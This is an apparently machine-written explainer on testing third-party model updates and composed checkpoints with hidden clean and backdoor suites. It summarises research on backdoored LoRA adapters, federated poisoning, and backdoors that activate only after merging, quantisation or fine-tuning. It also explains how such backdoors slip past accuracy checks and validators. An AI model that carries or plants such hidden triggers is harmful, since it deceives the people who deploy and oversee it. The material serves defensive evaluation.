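# Testing a model update and the resulting checkpoint on hidden clean and backdoor suites before accepting it

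## Model updates, backdoors and the decision to accept

A model update is a submitted change to the parameters of an existing machine-learning model, which are the numbers set by training that determine the model's outputs. Companies and research groups often take updates from people they cannot vouch for, such as a volunteer in a shared training run or a stranger who has published an add-on. Before accepting an update, they can run it and the model it produces on two sets of tests that the submitter has not seen. One set checks that the model's ordinary behaviour is intact, and the other is designed to provoke misbehaviour that the submitter may have planted.

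Suppose a team runs an application built on a large language model and wants a filter against prompt injection, which is user text containing instructions intended to hijack the model. On a public hub, the team finds a small add-on that an outsider trained for this job. The add-on attaches to an open language model and labels each incoming message INJECTION or BENIGN. The team must decide whether to deploy it.

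*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compares a clean adapter with a backdoored one, both trained for the same small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct. On the same 116 test messages, each adapter labelled 95.7% correctly and caught 55 of the 60 injections. When Lelle put a short phrase resembling a citation of a technical standard in front of those 60 injections, the clean adapter missed one and the backdoored adapter missed all 60.

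The team in the example can reproduce the first comparison but not the second, because it can only guess at the phrase. It has the weights of the add-on and the base model, knows the claimed task, and can run any input. It does not have the training data or reliable knowledge of the author.

### The terms

The add-on in this story is an adapter: a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. The common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. For a weight matrix $W$ in the model, a LoRA adapter stores two thin matrices $A$ and $B$, and their product (apart from a fixed scaling factor) is the change to $W$:

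$$W' = W + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

If $W$ is a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and the rank is 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold 32,000 numbers, compared with a million in $W$. This small size is why people can share adapters so easily.

An update can be an adapter, a gradient (the direction in which a training step would move each parameter) or a plain difference between two sets of weights. The base checkpoint is the saved model that receives the update. The composed checkpoint is the model that results when the owner combines the base checkpoint with this update alone or with several updates. In the formula above, $W$ belongs to the base checkpoint and $W'$ to the composed one.

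Poisoning is tampering with the training data or the update itself so that the model learns something its owner does not want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes data poisoning, in which the adversary controls part of the training data, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the parameters. An outsider who does the training and hands over the result can do either.

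A backdoor is attacker-chosen behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a phrase, a patch in the corner of an image or a topic of conversation. NIST's glossary adds that the trigger must be rare in normal use, so that it doesn't disturb everyday performance and make users suspicious. This rarity is the main reason acceptance testing is hard.

A backdoor of this kind also differs from a virus in a model file. Microsoft, which presented a scanner for backdoored language models in February 2026, distinguishes malicious code that runs when someone loads the file from conditional behaviour that training has put into the weights. Malware scanners are the first line of defence against the code, but they don't detect the learned behaviour, so the test suites check for it.

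Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, use the name "backdoor accuracy" for the same ratio:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(f) = \frac{|\{x \in X^* : f(x) = y_t\}|}{|X^*|}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X^*$ is a set of inputs that contain the trigger, and $y_t$ is the output the attacker wants. In Lelle's experiment, $X^*$ has 60 members and $y_t$ is BENIGN. The tampered adapter scores 60/60 (100%) and the honest one scores 1/60 (1.7%). Lelle also counts an unreadable answer as a success for the attacker, since a filter that gives one has not stopped anything. The honest adapter's score is above zero because any classifier makes some mistakes, so an ASR is only meaningful when compared with a clean model's ASR on the same inputs.

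Andreina and colleagues note that a defender cannot compute the ASR, because only the attacker knows $X^*$. This caveat applies to nearly every ASR in this literature, since the published figures come from researchers who planted the backdoor themselves and so know the trigger. A team that has downloaded an adapter can compute the ASR only over triggers it has thought of, so a low result may mean that the model is clean or that the team did not test the right trigger.

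### Where the decision arises

Federated learning is the setting with the largest literature on poisoned updates. Many devices or organisations train one shared model without pooling their data, and a central server coordinates them. Andreina and colleagues describe a round as follows. The server holds the current global model $G$ and picks $n$ clients at random from a much larger population of $N$. It sends them $G$. Each client $i$ trains $G$ on its own private data, obtains a local model $L_i$, and returns the update $U_i = L_i - G$. The server then forms the next global model:

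$$G' = G + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (L_i - G)$$

The learning rate $\lambda$ controls how far the global model moves. With $\lambda = N/n$, the new model is the average of the local ones. Suppose the server picks ten of 1,000 clients, and one parameter of the global model is 0.50. If nine clients' updates raise it by 0.02 and one lowers it by 0.08, the average change is +0.01 and the parameter becomes 0.51. The unusual update affects the result, but nobody could identify it from the result.

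A model update can leak information about the client's data, so many systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the combined result. The server can then judge only the composed checkpoint, even though one malicious client in one round can be enough to plant a backdoor.

Outsourced training raises the same question with a single submitter. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a user who specifies a neural network's architecture, leaves the computationally intensive training to a cloud provider or other trainer, and receives the trained parameters. It also describes a user who downloads a trained model from an online repository and retrains part of it for a new task.

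Open decentralised training accepts updates from strangers by design. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model that participants trained together over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Earlier efforts of this sort admitted only approved participants, but anyone with suitable hardware could join this one. A validator samples the submitted updates, measures the model's prediction error on small batches of data before and after applying each one, and uses the scores to choose which updates enter the round. This scoring favours updates that improve prediction on ordinary text, but a backdoor would hardly affect the score unless its trigger happened to appear in the batch.

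In the opening example of third-party adapters, the buyer usually gets the base model from a trusted source and the adapter from an untrusted one. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that the defender often needs to vet the adapter itself, which arrives before deployment and must be classified as benign or poisoned. Few users are required to do this. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), people download adapters and use them immediately, "without institutionalized review mechanisms".

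### Why one accuracy test is not enough

The obvious acceptance test is to keep some labelled examples back, run the new model on them and look at the score. Gu and colleagues wrote this rule down and then broke it. Their user accepts the returned model $F_{\Theta'}$ if its accuracy on a held-out validation set meets a target $a^*$:

$$\mathcal{A}(F_{\Theta'}, D_{valid}) \geq a^*$$

The target might come from experience, from a simpler model the user trained in-house, or from a contract with the trainer. The attacker never sees the validation set.

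Gu and colleagues tried the rule on a classifier of handwritten digits. An honestly trained network reached 99.5% accuracy. They then produced 90 backdoored versions, one for every pair of a true digit and a false one, using a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. On clean images, the error of the backdoored networks was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of the honest network, and sometimes slightly below it, so all 90 would have been accepted under any sensible $a^*$. On images with the bright pixel, the ASR was at least 99.91%.

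Gu and colleagues repeated the experiment with American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector without a backdoor averaged 90.0% on clean images. The three backdoored detectors averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, and mistook between 90% and 94% of the stickered stop signs for speed limit signs. A strict user might have questioned the 87.1%, but the 90.2% was higher than the score of the detector without a backdoor. Retraining did not reliably expose the problem either. When a backdoored American network was adapted to Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images, against 72.7% for a network adapted from one without a backdoor, so a user choosing by clean accuracy would have picked the backdoored one. On images with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, against 70.2% for the other network.

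A little arithmetic explains these results. Let $q$ be the share of test items that happen to contain the trigger, and suppose that the attacker's answer is always wrong. The measured accuracy is then roughly

$$(1-q)\cdot \mathcal{A}_{clean} + q\cdot(1-\mathrm{ASR})$$

If five items in 10,000 carry the trigger, even a perfect backdoor lowers measured accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which may well be less than the ordinary variation between two honest training runs. If no item carries it, $q$ is zero and the ASR drops out of the formula. Adding more test items of the same kind does not help, and neither does keeping them secret, since the attacker in *BadNets* passed a validation set that was already hidden. Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone is "not sufficient". The test also needs inputs of a different kind.

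### Two objects, two suites

Before deciding whether to accept a model update, the tester runs a clean suite and a backdoor suite. The clean suite consists of held-out tests of ordinary behaviour, with no trigger intentionally present. The backdoor suite contains possible triggers, which the tester uses to try to provoke a planted backdoor. Both suites are hidden if the submitter cannot see the items before the decision. Hiding them matters most against an adaptive attacker, who knows the test method and shapes the update to pass it.

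The suites can be run on the update alone or on the composed checkpoint. An update cannot answer questions by itself, so testing it alone means applying only that update to a trusted copy of the base checkpoint. The composed checkpoint is the model the owner intends to put into service, with all accepted updates applied. Running both suites on each gives four tests.

| | Clean suite | Backdoor suite |
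|---|---|---|
| **The update, alone on a trusted base checkpoint** | Does this contribution damage ordinary behaviour? | Do possible triggers bring out behaviour that the base checkpoint lacks? |
| **The composed checkpoint** | Does the model that will run still do its job? | Do possible triggers bring out unwanted behaviour in the model that will run? |

If a team attaches one adapter to one trusted base model and deploys exactly that, the two rows are largely the same. They differ more when other updates or further adaptation are involved. *LoRAScan* (2026) warns that merging an adapter into its base model can dilute the signals a defender would use to recognise a backdoor, which is a reason to examine the update separately. A backdoor can also stay almost inactive until the model is adapted. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*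 (2026) describes image models on which a trigger worked 0.10% of the time before the user adapted them and close to 99% afterwards.

This four-part design combines practices that already exist separately, but it is not an established standard. The validator in the Covenant run performs the top-left test. The user in *BadNets* performs the bottom-left test, as do the clients in *BaFFLe*, who vote on each new global model after trying it on their own data. Lelle also ran adapters against a list of candidate phrases, which belongs in the right-hand column. None of these examples covers the whole table. NIST still describes the design of models that withstand supply-chain poisoning as "a critical open problem".

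The tester also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for accepting or rejecting based on the results. The simplest rule requires a pass in all four cells. Any such rule can lead to a false acceptance, where a poisoned update or model is accepted, or a false rejection, where a clean one is rejected. The detection rate is the share of poisoned submissions that the test rejects, so the false acceptance rate is 100% minus the detection rate. The false rejection rate, which most papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of clean submissions that the test rejects.

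Lelle's two adapters have identical accuracy on clean messages, so no threshold on that score can separate them. If the team requires 95%, it accepts both, and one of them is a false acceptance. If it requires 96%, it rejects both, including the one from an honest contributor. Almost any threshold on the 60 triggered messages would separate them, but only if the team had thought to test the trigger phrase.

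## Testing the update alone and the checkpoint it produces

To test an update alone, the tester runs both suites on a trusted base checkpoint with and without the update and compares the scores. The composed checkpoint may differ from that test model by including other people's updates, applying this one at a fraction of its strength, or storing its weights at lower precision.

### How the two models are built

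The simplest update is a weight difference. The submitter trains a copy of the base weights $W$ until they become $W_i$, and sends $\Delta W_i = W_i - W$. The model for testing that update alone is

$$W_{alone} = W + \Delta W_i$$

and the checkpoint composed from $n$ updates is

$$W' = W + \sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i\,\Delta W_i$$

where $m_i$ is the merge weight, the strength at which the owner applies update $i$. With one update and a merge weight of 1, the two models are identical.

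A LoRA adapter fits the same formulas once the tester has worked out its weight difference, including the scaling factor:

$$\Delta W_i = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a constant that the adapter's author sets in its configuration file. With $r = 16$ and $\alpha = 32$, the factor is 2. A tester who leaves out this factor when multiplying $B$ by $A$ runs the adapter at half strength and might miss a backdoor that works at full strength.

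In federated averaging, the server multiplies each client's update $L_i - G$ by the merge weight $\lambda/N$ before adding it to the global model $G$. This weight is 1/10 when the server takes a plain average of ten clients. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for backdoor attacks in federated learning, uses the plain average as its baseline. Applying one client's update alone at full strength gives $G + (L_i - G) = L_i$, the client's own local model.

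The tester has to choose how strongly to apply the update when testing it alone. Full strength usually makes a planted backdoor easiest to trigger. A lower strength better reflects how the update will behave in the composed model, but it makes the backdoor harder to find.

### How Gauntlet scores a contribution

Gauntlet, the scoring system used for Covenant-72B, tests updates one at a time and at reduced strength. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) introduced it on an earlier model with 1.2 billion parameters. Participants submit pseudo-gradients, which are the shared model's weights minus their own weights after local training. The system therefore applies an update by subtracting the pseudo-gradient from the shared weights.

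At the start of a round, each participant receives an assigned portion of the training data. The participant trains on it and uploads a pseudo-gradient $\Delta$ during a short window at the end of the round. The validator then picks a few participants at random and scores each contribution by the change it makes to the model's loss (its prediction error) on a small batch of data $D$:

$$\mathrm{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

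A positive score means the contribution reduced the error. The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the real run's learning rate because a single contribution is noisier than an average of many.

The validator calculates this score twice, once on the participant's assigned data and once on random data assigned to nobody in particular. Training should lower the loss most on the examples it used. Suppose the loss is 2.500 on both batches before the update. An honest contribution might lower it to 2.485 on the assigned data and 2.490 on the random data. The gain is larger on the assigned data, so the validator records +1. Someone who copied another participant's work might lower it to 2.491 on the assigned data and 2.489 on the random data. The gain is larger on the random data, so the validator records −1.

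One such comparison could easily go wrong by chance, so the validator keeps a running average $\mu$ for each participant:

$$\mu \leftarrow \gamma\mu + (1-\gamma)\cdot(\pm 1)$$

If $\gamma$ were 0.9 and a participant's average were 0.5, a good result would raise the average to 0.55 and a bad one would lower it to 0.35. Participants who ignore their assigned data should get about as many good results as bad ones, so their averages should drift towards zero.

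Loss scores also vary a lot from one round to the next. The validator therefore ranks contributions tested in the same round by their gains on random data, and uses the ranks to update a rating for each participant, much as a multiplayer game rates its players. The participant's final score is this rating multiplied by $\mu$. Checks that need less compute run on more participants and look for late uploads, wrong formats and out-of-sync copies of the model. Each failed check multiplies $\mu$ by 0.75, so four failures cut it to about a third. The 1.2-billion-parameter run averaged the contributions of the 15 highest-scoring participants with equal weight. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues also scaled each contribution relative to the median size, so that no participant could dominate the average by sending an unusually large one.

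This system is good at finding participants who do little or no useful work. In simulations by Lidin and colleagues, a participant who trained on twice the usual amount of data rose in the ratings, and one whose copy of the model was three rounds out of date soon fell behind.

It still does not test for backdoors, because a participant could train properly on the assigned data, also plant a backdoor, and score well on both batches. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss some malicious behaviour and that a single bad contribution can do damage before the participant's score falls.

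A second gap is that Gauntlet mainly tests whether a contributor can be trusted, whereas an acceptance test has to check the particular update. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validators could compare only five participants per round, but 15 contributions entered the average. Most were included because of the participant's record, without a loss test in that round, so an attacker with a good record could get a harmful update into the average.

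### When the two results disagree

If the update and the composed checkpoint both pass, the owner can accept both, at least on the evidence of these suites. If both fail, the owner should reject the checkpoint, and the update is the likely cause. The owner can check for other problems by rebuilding the checkpoint without that update and testing it again.

The update may also fail alone while the composed checkpoint passes, for example when averaging dilutes a backdoor. Suppose a filter scores each message for INJECTION and BENIGN and chooses the label with the higher score. On the base checkpoint, INJECTION leads on all of 100 injections that contain the trigger, by margins spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. One update contains a backdoor that shifts the margin 8 points towards BENIGN whenever the trigger is present. Applied alone, the update flips the 80 messages with margins below 8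 points, so the ASR is 80%.

Now the owner averages this update with nine others that have no effect on the triggered messages. The shift becomes

$$\frac{8 + 9 \times 0}{10} = 0.8 \text{ points}$$

and only messages with a lead of less than 0.8 points flip. The ASR falls to 8%. On a backdoor suite with 60 such messages, the tester would see 48 failures for the update alone but only about five for the composed checkpoint, which could pass for ordinary error. (The calculation treats the scores as moving in proportion to the weights. In a real neural network this is only roughly true, and only for small changes.)

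The owner should still reject the update. If three of the ten contributors submitted the same backdoor, the shift would be 2.4 points and the ASR 24%. If one contributor submitted it in ten successive rounds and nothing undid it in between, the small shifts would add up to the original 8 points.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, report that earlier backdoor attacks fail in federated learning, where the server averages the attacker's model with hundreds or thousands of honest ones. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposes merging a suspect language model with others as a defence that needs no retraining. But averaging reliably dilutes a backdoor only if the updates are similar in size and the attacker has not planned for it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues designed an attack in which one participant, in a single round, gave the joint model 100% accuracy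 on the backdoor task. This is a good reason to limit the size of each contribution, as the Covenant-72B run did, though a size limit does not show whether a contribution is clean.

In the remaining case, the update passes alone but the composed checkpoint fails. Another update may have caused the failure, or the owner may have assembled the checkpoint incorrectly. The owner can look for the cause by leaving out one update at a time, which takes ten extra checkpoints for ten updates. If the checkpoint passes without a particular update, that update is at least part of the cause.

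Sometimes a failure appears only when updates are combined. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Purity to Peril*, used their MergeBackdoor framework to show that models with an ASR no better than random guessing when tested separately can merge into a model with an ASR of nearly 100%. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, report a similar result for safety training, in which individually harmless language models became severely misaligned after merging. Testing every component on its own would not have caught either problem, however good the suite. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the merged model. Leaving out either member of such a pair would remove the failure, so the search described above would flag both.

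### Why secure aggregation leaves one test

Secure aggregation removes this choice because the server cannot see individual updates. *DisAgg* (2026), which proposes a more efficient protocol of this kind, describes clients who hide their updates behind numerical masks that the server can remove only from the total. Suppose three clients have the values 4, 7 and 2, and add the masks +5, −9 and +4, which sum to zero. The server receives 9, −2 and 6. It can add these to get the correct total, 13, but it cannot tell from the 9 that the first client's value was 4. Real protocols mask every parameter and use arithmetic that hides the individual values completely.

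*CQSA* (2026), which also concerns secure aggregation, notes that the server is less able to detect misbehaving clients when it can test only the composed checkpoint. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that the server cannot trace an anomaly to the person who caused it. This is why the clients in Andreina and colleagues' system vote only on the global model. If that model fails, the server must discard the whole round, including the honest clients' work.

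A compromise may be possible in large systems. The protocol's overhead grows with the square of the number of users, which in practice limits it to hundreds at a time. The system in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) therefore runs the protocol separately on groups of devices of a minimum size and produces an intermediate sum for each group. A server with access to those sums could test each group's average as if it were one update. With 1,000 clients in groups of 100, a poisoned update would have a weight of 1/100 in the test instead of 1/1,000. Rejecting the group would still discard up to 99 honest contributions, and smaller groups would give the clients less privacy.

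### Testing the model that will run

A passed test applies only to the tested combination of files and settings, including the base version and the merge weight. If the tester adds an adapter to version 1 of a model and the owner deploys it on version 2, the sum $W + \Delta W$ is a different, untested model. A mismatch can also make an honest update look bad, as happened to the out-of-date participant in the Gauntlet simulations. In the filter example, merging the update at a weight of 0.3 would move the scores by 2.4 points and give an ASR of 24%, but merging it at a weight of 1 would give an ASR of 80%.

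Numerical precision is easier to overlook. Owners often quantise a model before deployment, which means that they round its weights to a small set of values to save memory. In its simplest form,

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

where $s$ is the distance between neighbouring values. Take a single weight of 0.26, an adapter that adds 0.02, and $s = 0.1$. Without rounding, the result is 0.28. If the owner rounds the base and then attaches the adapter, it is 0.32. If the owner merges the adapter first and then rounds, it is 0.30. The same two files have produced three different models.

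In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made three backdoored adapters for trustworthy base models. The adapters were for content moderation, financial sentiment and choosing which software function to call. The backdoor worked only when the base was quantised. It affected a chosen class of ordinary inputs, such as requests about a controlled substance, and needed no special phrase. The table gives the ASR before quantisation and the range across five methods of quantising to 4 bits per weight.

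| Adapter | Backdoored, full precision | Backdoored, 4-bit base | Honest adapter, 4-bit base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 7.3% | 47.7–94.0% | 6.7–10.0% |
| Financial sentiment | 1.3% | 94.3–100% | 0–4.3% |
| Function choice | 0% | 88.0–97.6% | 0% |

The honest moderation adapter also scored 7.3% at full precision, so even a backdoor suite with exactly the right inputs could have missed the backdoor. A clean suite would not have exposed it either, because the backdoored adapter did slightly better than the honest one on ordinary messages.

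Testing with a different form of quantisation is not a safe substitute. When Li and colleagues ran the backdoored moderation adapter on an 8-bit base, its ASR was 12.2%, against 6.7% for the honest adapter. On a base that a different toolkit had reduced to 4 bits, the backdoored adapter's ASR was 43.7%. Even the name of the method is not enough to identify the model, because some methods, such as GPTQ, use sample text to decide how to round. Across four GPTQ versions that differed only in their sample text, the ASR ranged from 24.7% to 53.3%.

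Whole models from untrusted sources have the same weakness. Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, made two English–Ukrainian translation models that never swapped "friend" and "foe" in their full-precision tests. After quantisation, the models swapped between 56% and 85% of these terms. In a separate experiment, the researchers prepared one of the models for an 8-bit format. It swapped 84% of the terms in that format, 46% in one 4-bit format and 5% in two others, so a tester who used only one of the last two might have concluded that the model was nearly clean. The test messages were synthetic, and the researchers note that the loss of general translation quality might be noticeable under a strict acceptance threshold.

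*Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem in GGUF, a family of formats people commonly use to run language models on their own computers. Across three models and nine GGUF data types, it reports a gap of 88.7 percentage points for a backdoor that makes the model write insecure code.

Li and colleagues propose a paired audit to catch such changes. The tester puts the same labelled questions to the adapter on the full-precision base and on the quantised base, with identical prompts and no randomness in the answers. For each group of questions, the tester counts the answers that were acceptable before quantisation and unacceptable afterwards:

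$$H_c = \frac{\text{answers in group } c \text{ that went from right to wrong}}{\text{all questions in group } c}$$

The audit rejects the combination if $H_c$ exceeds the owner's limit for any group. Answers that improve do not cancel out those that get worse. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions concern drugs, and quantisation turns 32 of those 50 answers from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by only 3.1 percentage points, but $H_c$ for the drug questions is 64%. The tester does not need to know the attacker's aim or have an honest adapter for comparison, but the questions must cover the affected subject, and the tester must repeat the audit whenever the deployment settings change.

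Further training also produces a new model, so an owner who plans to adapt a model needs to run the suites again afterwards. The image models in the Help Net Security article come from *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), and their backdoor stays dormant until the user adapts them. *Watch your steps* (2025) describes language models that appear harmless when released and misbehave after the user fine-tunes them, even though the attacker doesn't control the data. Fine-tuning may instead weaken an existing backdoor, but in one experiment in *MetaBackdoor* (2026) the ASR was still about 40% after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy on that task looked normal.

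### When one test is enough

The owner needs only one test if both tests would use the same model. For example, the team with the prompt-injection filter needs only one test if it runs both suites on the filter exactly as it will be deployed and changes nothing afterwards.

In all other cases, the composed checkpoint needs its own test, because separate tests of the updates cannot rule out a problem that appears only when they are combined. The test of the update alone is easier to skip. Someone who merges several adapters once and is willing to discard the result if it fails may not need to know which adapter was responsible. Skipping this test risks letting a diluted backdoor through, which matters more when the owner will accept further updates from the same person or reuse the adapter elsewhere at a higher merge weight. The owner of a long training run should therefore test individual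 updates wherever they can see them.

The operators of a public hub can test an adapter on a reference copy of the base model. They do not know which other adapters a user will add or how that user will quantise the result, so the user still has to test the composed checkpoint.

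## How the clean suite compares ordinary behaviour before and after

The clean suite checks whether an update has made any ordinary answers worse. Researchers tried this kind of comparison on single emails long before anyone shared LoRA adapters.

### Reject On Negative Impact

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues studied SpamBayes, a filter that learns from labelled emails which words tend to occur in spam. They showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that an attacker could ruin the filter by sending it spam full of everyday words. After training on these messages, the filter treated ordinary words as signs of spam and blocked legitimate email. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 were enough to make it useless.

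Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each email before the filter learns from it. The tester draws 20 emails for training and 50 for validation from existing mail. The tester trains one filter on the 20 emails and another on the same 20 plus the suspect email, then counts how many more validation emails the second filter gets wrong. The tester repeats this five times with fresh samples and discards the suspect email if the average increase in errors is large.

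Nelson and colleagues tried RONI on 105 attack emails and 120 ordinary spam emails. Each attack email lost the filter an average of at least 6.8 correct classifications among the roughly 25 legitimate messages in the validation set. For ordinary spam emails, the average loss was never more than 4.4. Any threshold between those two numbers would have caught every attack without a false rejection. Rejecting every email that did any harm would have been too strict, because honest contributions did some harm too. The tiny training set probably made the attacks easier to detect, because one email among 21 has far more influence than one among 10,000.

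RONI failed against a more selective attack. For example, a dishonest contractor who wants a customer's spam filter to block a rival's bid might send spam containing words likely to appear in that bid, such as the rival's name and products. RONI could not distinguish these emails from ordinary spam, because they affected how the filter treated a future message that was unlike the validation emails. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu et al., 2018) describes a variant called targeted RONI, which measures the effect on the target alone. The defender must know the target to use it, and someone testing for an unknown backdoor does not.

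Suciu and colleagues also object that RONI requires the defender to train another classifier for every suspect example. This is much less of a problem for model updates, because the contributor has already done the training and the tester only has to apply the update and run the suite again.

### Error-based and loss-based rejection

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted RONI to federated learning. For each client's contribution, the server builds a global model $A$ that includes it and a global model $B$ that leaves it out. It runs both on a small validation set and calculates

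$$\text{error impact} = E_A - E_B, \qquad \text{loss impact} = L_A - L_B$$

where $E$ is the error rate and $L$ is the loss. Error-based rejection removes the $c$ contributions with the largest error impact, and loss-based rejection removes the $c$ with the largest loss impact. The server must choose $c$ as an upper limit on the number of malicious clients.

Loss can reveal damage that has not yet changed an answer. If a model's confidence in the correct label falls from 90% to 60%, the answer is still right, so the error rate stays the same. But the classifier's loss, usually the negative logarithm of that confidence, rises from 0.11 to 0.51.

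Fang and colleagues simulated 100 clients, of which 20 were malicious, and gave the server 100 validation images of handwritten digits. The attackers wanted to ruin overall accuracy, not plant a backdoor, so this should have been an easy case for a clean suite. The server combined the contributions using one of three methods designed to resist outliers. Krum selects the local model closest to its neighbours, the trimmed mean drops extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value. The table gives the final model's error rate.

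| Method, and the attack on it | No attack | Attack, no rejection | Error-based rejection | Loss-based rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, attack designed for Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% |
| Trimmed mean, attack designed for trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% |
| Median, attack designed for trimmed mean | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Loss-based rejection undid the damage in two of the three cases. Error-based rejection barely helped, and with the median it increased the error. Fang and colleagues attribute such increases to the removal of honest contributions. The small validation set may also be part of the problem. With 100 images, leaving out one client in 100 will often change none of the model's answers, so the error rate gives the server little basis for ranking clients.

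Neither rule kept Krum from failing, possibly because leaving out a single contribution reveals little when several attackers submit similar ones. If the server removes the poisoned model that Krum selected, Krum may select another poisoned model, so each one seems to have no effect.

Both rules also remove $c$ contributions even if every client is honest. This is tolerable in a large average, and in these experiments it did not noticeably raise the error without an attack. But someone deciding whether to accept a single adapter needs a rule that can accept it.

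### When equal scores hide a change

An error rate also loses information by adding everything up. Suppose a message filter labels 900 of 1,000 ordinary messages correctly before an update, and 900 after it. The two checkpoints have the same accuracy, but they do not get the same messages right:

| Messages | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 about invoices | 12 | 1 |
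| 900 about other subjects | 1 | 12 |
| All 1,000 | 13 | 13 |

The filter has become clearly worse at handling invoices. A paired comparison, like the audit for quantised models, reveals this.

An exact sign test can then show whether the losses are more than chance. It ignores every item whose result stayed the same. If the update had no tendency to help or harm, each changed item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The probability of at least $b$ losses among $n$ changed items is

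$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

For all the messages together, $b = 13$ and $n = 26$, which gives $p = 0.58$ and no sign of a problem. For the invoices, $b = 12$ and $n = 13$, so $p = 14/8192$, or about 0.0017. If the tester had divided the suite into ten groups and tested each one, a cautious correction would multiply this by ten to give 0.017, which would still be unusual. The tester must define the groups before looking at the results, because someone who has seen them can always pick out 13 changed items that mostly got worse.

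Pairing also makes a small overall decline easier to detect. Suppose another update causes 13 losses and one gain, so the score falls from 900 to 888. If the tester treated the scores as coming from separate sets of messages, the drop would be less than one standard error and look like noise. A sign test on the 14 changes gives $p = 15/16384$, or about 0.0009.

A small $p$ can come from an honest contributor as well as a malicious one. An honest update trained mainly on one hospital's scans might improve results for that hospital's patients and worsen them for others. The tester therefore also needs to know how much honest updates usually change the answers.

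### How BaFFLe works

BaFFLe, the federated learning system in which clients vote on the global model, uses previously accepted models as its reference. In each round, the server sends ten randomly chosen clients the new global model and the last $\ell + 1$ models it accepted, where $\ell$ is called the look-back window. Each client tests all these models on its private data, which the attacker has not seen.

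The client looks at errors separately for each class. For a class $y$, it counts the items of that class that the model gets wrong, and the items of other classes that the model wrongly assigns to $y$. It divides both counts by the size of its dataset $D$ and calculates how much they changed between the previous model $f$ and the new model $f'$:

$$v^s_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{y \to *} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{y \to *}$$

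$$v^t_y = \mathrm{err}_D(f)^{* \to y} - \mathrm{err}_D(f')^{* \to y}$$

Suppose a client has 500 images. The previous model misclassified 10 cars and the new one misclassifies 20, so the first number for cars is 0.02 − 0.04 = −0.02. The previous model wrongly labelled 5 images as birds and the new one wrongly labels 15, so the second number for birds is 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02. Gains on other classes could leave total accuracy unchanged, but these two numbers would still be −0.02.

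With ten classes, the client gets 20 numbers for each new model and treats them as one point in a 20-dimensional space. It does the same for each pair of consecutive models in the history. If the new point lies far from the earlier ones, the latest update has changed the model in an unusual way.

The client measures this with the Local Outlier Factor, a standard method for finding points that are more isolated than their neighbours. Roughly,

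$$\mathrm{LOF}_k(x) \approx \frac{\text{typical distance from } x \text{ to its } k \text{ nearest neighbours}}{\text{typical distance from those neighbours to their own}}$$

If the new point is 0.020 from its neighbours and they are 0.005 from theirs, the factor is about 4. A point in the middle of an even cluster has a factor of about 1. The factor improves on a fixed limit on error changes because it accounts for how much the model has been changing recently.

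Andreina and colleagues set $k$ to half the look-back window. The client votes to reject if the new factor exceeds the average factor of the accepted models in the last quarter of the window. For $\ell = 20$, this means ten neighbours and an average over five models. Some honest updates will exceed the average, so the server does not rely on a single client.

The server rejects the new model if at least $q$ of the $n$ validating clients vote against it, and goes back to the previous one. If up to $n_M$ of the validators are malicious, $q$ must satisfy

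$$n_M < q \leq n - n_M$$

The left side prevents malicious clients from blocking a clean model by themselves. The right side ensures that honest clients have enough votes to reject a poisoned model even if every malicious client votes to accept it. With ten validators, $q$ can be anything from 4 to 7 if three are attackers, but no value works if five are.

This condition assumes that honest clients always judge correctly, but a client with few images of the affected class may not. If only a fraction $\rho$ of the honest clients are right, Andreina and colleagues tighten the condition to

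$$n_M + (1-\rho)(n - n_M) < q \leq \rho(n - n_M)$$

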